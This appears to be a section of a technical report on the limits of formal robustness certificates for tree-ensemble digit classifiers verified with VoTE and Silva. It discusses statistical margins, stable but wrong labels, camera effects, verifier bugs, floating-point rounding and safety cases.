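The certificate covers one trained model and one image file. Training again with the same settings can produce different trees, which need a new check. Processing an image before classification can also take it outside the certificate. Each MNIST digit was scaled to fit a 20 × 20 square and centred by its centre of mass. A device that repeats these steps on a tilted digit also resizes and shifts it slightly, and a certificate for rotation alone does not cover those changes.

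### From one image to a share of images

The robustness of 40.89% is exact for the 10,000 test digits. As an estimate for new digits, it has a margin of about ±1 percentage point at 95% confidence, by this report's calculation. For the most accurate letter model, which passed on 10 of 10,000 letters, the same approach gives a range of 0.05% to 0.18%.

These margins assume that the test images are independent of each other. But many of the digits share a writer, and digits in the same handwriting may tend to pass or fail together. In a hypothetical test set where 250 people each wrote 40 digits, and results for the same person's digits had a correlation of 0.05, the margin would grow to about ±1.7 points.

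Choosing the best of twelve digit models by their test results can also inflate the chosen model's result. The effect must be small here, because the second-best model reached only 31.00%.

A change in where the images come from could matter far more. The 40.89% would be a poor guide to digits photographed on crumpled receipts, and no margin of error would show this. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) survey proofs for systems that use neural networks for vision in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*. They stress that a dataset used to estimate error rates must accurately reflect the system's operating conditions.

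### A stable label can still be wrong

A device can build a box for a new image and check it without knowing the image's true label. If the check passes, the predicted label would stay the same under the stated changes, but it may still be wrong.

Stable labels seem to be right more often than other labels. The table uses Ranzato and Zanella's figures for forests on MNIST, where each pixel could change by one grey level. The last column was calculated for this report.

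| Trees × depth | Wrong labels among all digits | Wrong labels among stable digits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| 25 × 5 | 14.4% | 2.5% |
| 25 × 25 | 3.8% | about 0.3% |

The 2023 results cannot confirm this pattern, because VoTE may have failed every mislabelled image automatically.

Another difficulty is that new images may already be tilted. If a camera captures a digit tilted by 7 degrees, a check of further rotations from 0 to 10 degrees covers tilts of 7 to 17 degrees and leaves out the upright digit. The device would also have to check rotations in the other direction. Even then, rotating the tilted image back would blur it, so the box might not contain the upright digit exactly as a camera would record it.

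### Photographs of a tilted sign

The certificate covers the rotation of a flat image about its centre, but not the change in an object's apparent shape when a camera views it from a different angle. Viewed from 30 degrees to the side, a square sign looks about 13% narrower than from the front but almost as tall (this report's calculation). No rotation or uniform zoom produces that shape. If the sign is 20 pixels wide, each side edge moves inwards by about 1.3 pixels, which can turn a white pixel black.

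The certificate also does not cover blur, shadows or obstacles. When movement smears a one-pixel-wide white line across three pixels, its brightness drops from 255 to 85. A shadow across half the sign can easily darken that half by 100 grey levels, and a branch can hide part of the sign.

Proving anything about such scenes requires a mathematical description of the camera and its surroundings, which Mitra and colleagues call complex and hard to model. Some of the methods they survey use a geometric model of the scene, and others use a neural network trained to generate camera-like images. The proof covers only images that the geometric model or the network can produce.

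VoTE's author, Törnblom, claims less than the road-sign scenario might suggest. *Formal Reasoning about Input-Output Relations of Tree Ensembles* lists robustness against certain types of additive noise among the properties that formal methods can verify for complex ensembles, but not robustness against rotation or zoom.

Certifying a wider range of angles does not always make a certificate more valuable. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a classifier that kept the label 6 through that turn would misread it. To set the range, the domain expert whom Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani recommend could show people the rotated images and end the range before they start to disagree about the label (this report's suggestion).

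### Bugs in the verifiers

The claims so far assume that the verifier works correctly. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models* (Törnblom, 2020) describes a six-week project at Linköping University that compared VoTE with Silva. The two tools gave different robustness figures, and the comparison uncovered bugs in both. The project's summary does not describe the bugs, so it is unclear whether they let unstable boxes pass, which would invalidate certificates, or only rejected stable ones.

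Ranzato and Zanella had already noticed differences of up to 3.6 percentage points, though between separately trained models. In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found equal totals on identical models. This is reassuring, but the tools may still have passed different images, so comparing the results image by image would be a stronger test.

The 2023 experiments also relied on new code to build the boxes and compute the four shares, and the 2021 comparison could not have tested that code. Silva's software description, abstract-machine-learning's *Silva* (2019), lists an option to read the permitted changes from a file, so Silva could check the same boxes independently. Any mistake in the boxes would still affect both verifiers unless someone wrote a second program to build them.

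Silva's default settings could invalidate such a comparison. By default, the permitted change is zero, so Silva checks only the original image. The default voting rule also gives each tree one vote, while a scikit-learn forest averages the trees' scores, and a proof for one rule does not apply to the other. In Ranzato and Zanella's tests, a forest with 5 trees of depth 5 labelled 66.7% of digits correctly with one vote per tree and 76.4% with averaging.

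Results from tools built for two labels need even more care when the classifier has more than two. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, by Devos, Cascioli and Davis, describes a one-versus-other strategy that splits a many-label problem into two-label problems. For a digit classifier, a pass against only the most likely of the nine rival labels does not certify the prediction, because a changed image could still receive one of the other eight.

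### Rounding in the classifier

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about a classifier slightly different from the one in use. The completeness proofs assume exact scores and thresholds, but computers round most fractions to about 7 significant digits in 32-bit format and 16 in 64-bit format.

Rounding can determine which label wins a close vote. In this report's example, three trees give label A the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and label B the scores 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each tree splits the remaining score evenly among the other eight labels.

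| Order of addition (64-bit) | Total for A | Total for B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.6 | Tie |
| First tree to last | 0.6000000000000001 | 0.6 | A |
| Last tree to first | 0.6 | 0.6000000000000001 | B |

A program that adds the trees in parallel could produce either label for the same image.

Rescaling pixels to run from 0 to 1 can make a threshold test give the wrong result. Grey level 100 becomes 100/255, which is about 6 billionths larger in 32-bit format than in 64-bit format. If the pixel is in 32-bit format and the threshold in 64-bit format, a pixel at exactly that level fails the test "at most 100/255". Keeping the 0 to 255 scale avoids this problem for 8-bit images, because both formats store whole and half grey levels exactly.

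Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report that the verifier VoTE stores leaf scores as 64-bit floating-point numbers, whereas Silva, another verifier, stores them as 32-bit integers and then normalises them. They checked that conversion had not changed the models. A designer could likewise run the converted model and the deployed software on the same images and compare the labels, although matching labels would not prove that the two agree on every image.

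The public descriptions of Silva and of Törnblom's VoTE mention no allowance for rounding. Adding one should take little work. With 20 trees and scores between 0 and 1, rounding in 32-bit format changes the difference between two labels' totals by less than 0.00005, by this report's estimate. The verifier could therefore require the original label to lead by at least 0.00005 everywhere in a box before passing it. Boosted models can have larger scores and would need a proportionally larger margin. Widening each pixel's interval by 0.001 grey levels would cover the rounding of thresholds.

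### Certificates in a safety case

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani want their certificates to support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. They say that stability alone is generally not enough to ensure safety, because safety engineers set much richer requirements. VoTE can check some of those requirements too. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used it in 2021 to verify application-specific properties of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

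In the road-sign example, the requirement might be that the car stops at every stop sign. Before the classifier can label a sign, other software has to find it in the camera picture and crop it to the right size. Afterwards, the car has to combine the labels from successive pictures and brake in time. A certificate supports one small part of the argument that the car meets the requirement, namely that a small tilt does not change the label of one cropped picture.

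Mitra and colleagues describe how researchers linked the two levels for a neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. There, the requirement was that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway. The method works in three steps:

1. Measure on a representative dataset how often each true position leads to each estimated position.
2. Combine these rates with a model of the controller and of the aircraft's motion.
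3. Calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, with a confidence interval.

The researchers also checked individual inputs while the system was running to filter out images on which the network behaves incorrectly.

By this report's reasoning, a tree certificate could serve as such a guard. The device would act on a label only if the image's box passed, and would otherwise slow down or rely on another sensor. For the boosted model with 5 trees of depth 5, one check takes about 26 microseconds on average, although building the box also requires rotating the image 1,001 times. The guard would probably interrupt the device too often for most designers to accept. It would reject at least 38.67% of digits like those in the test set, because the model labels that many correctly without being provably stable on them.

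It is also unclear how much a regulator would value such evidence. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that safety-critical systems are strictly regulated, but they cite no aviation or road-vehicle standard that accepts stability proofs for tree ensembles. Their source on safety cases is a report about industry and healthcare.
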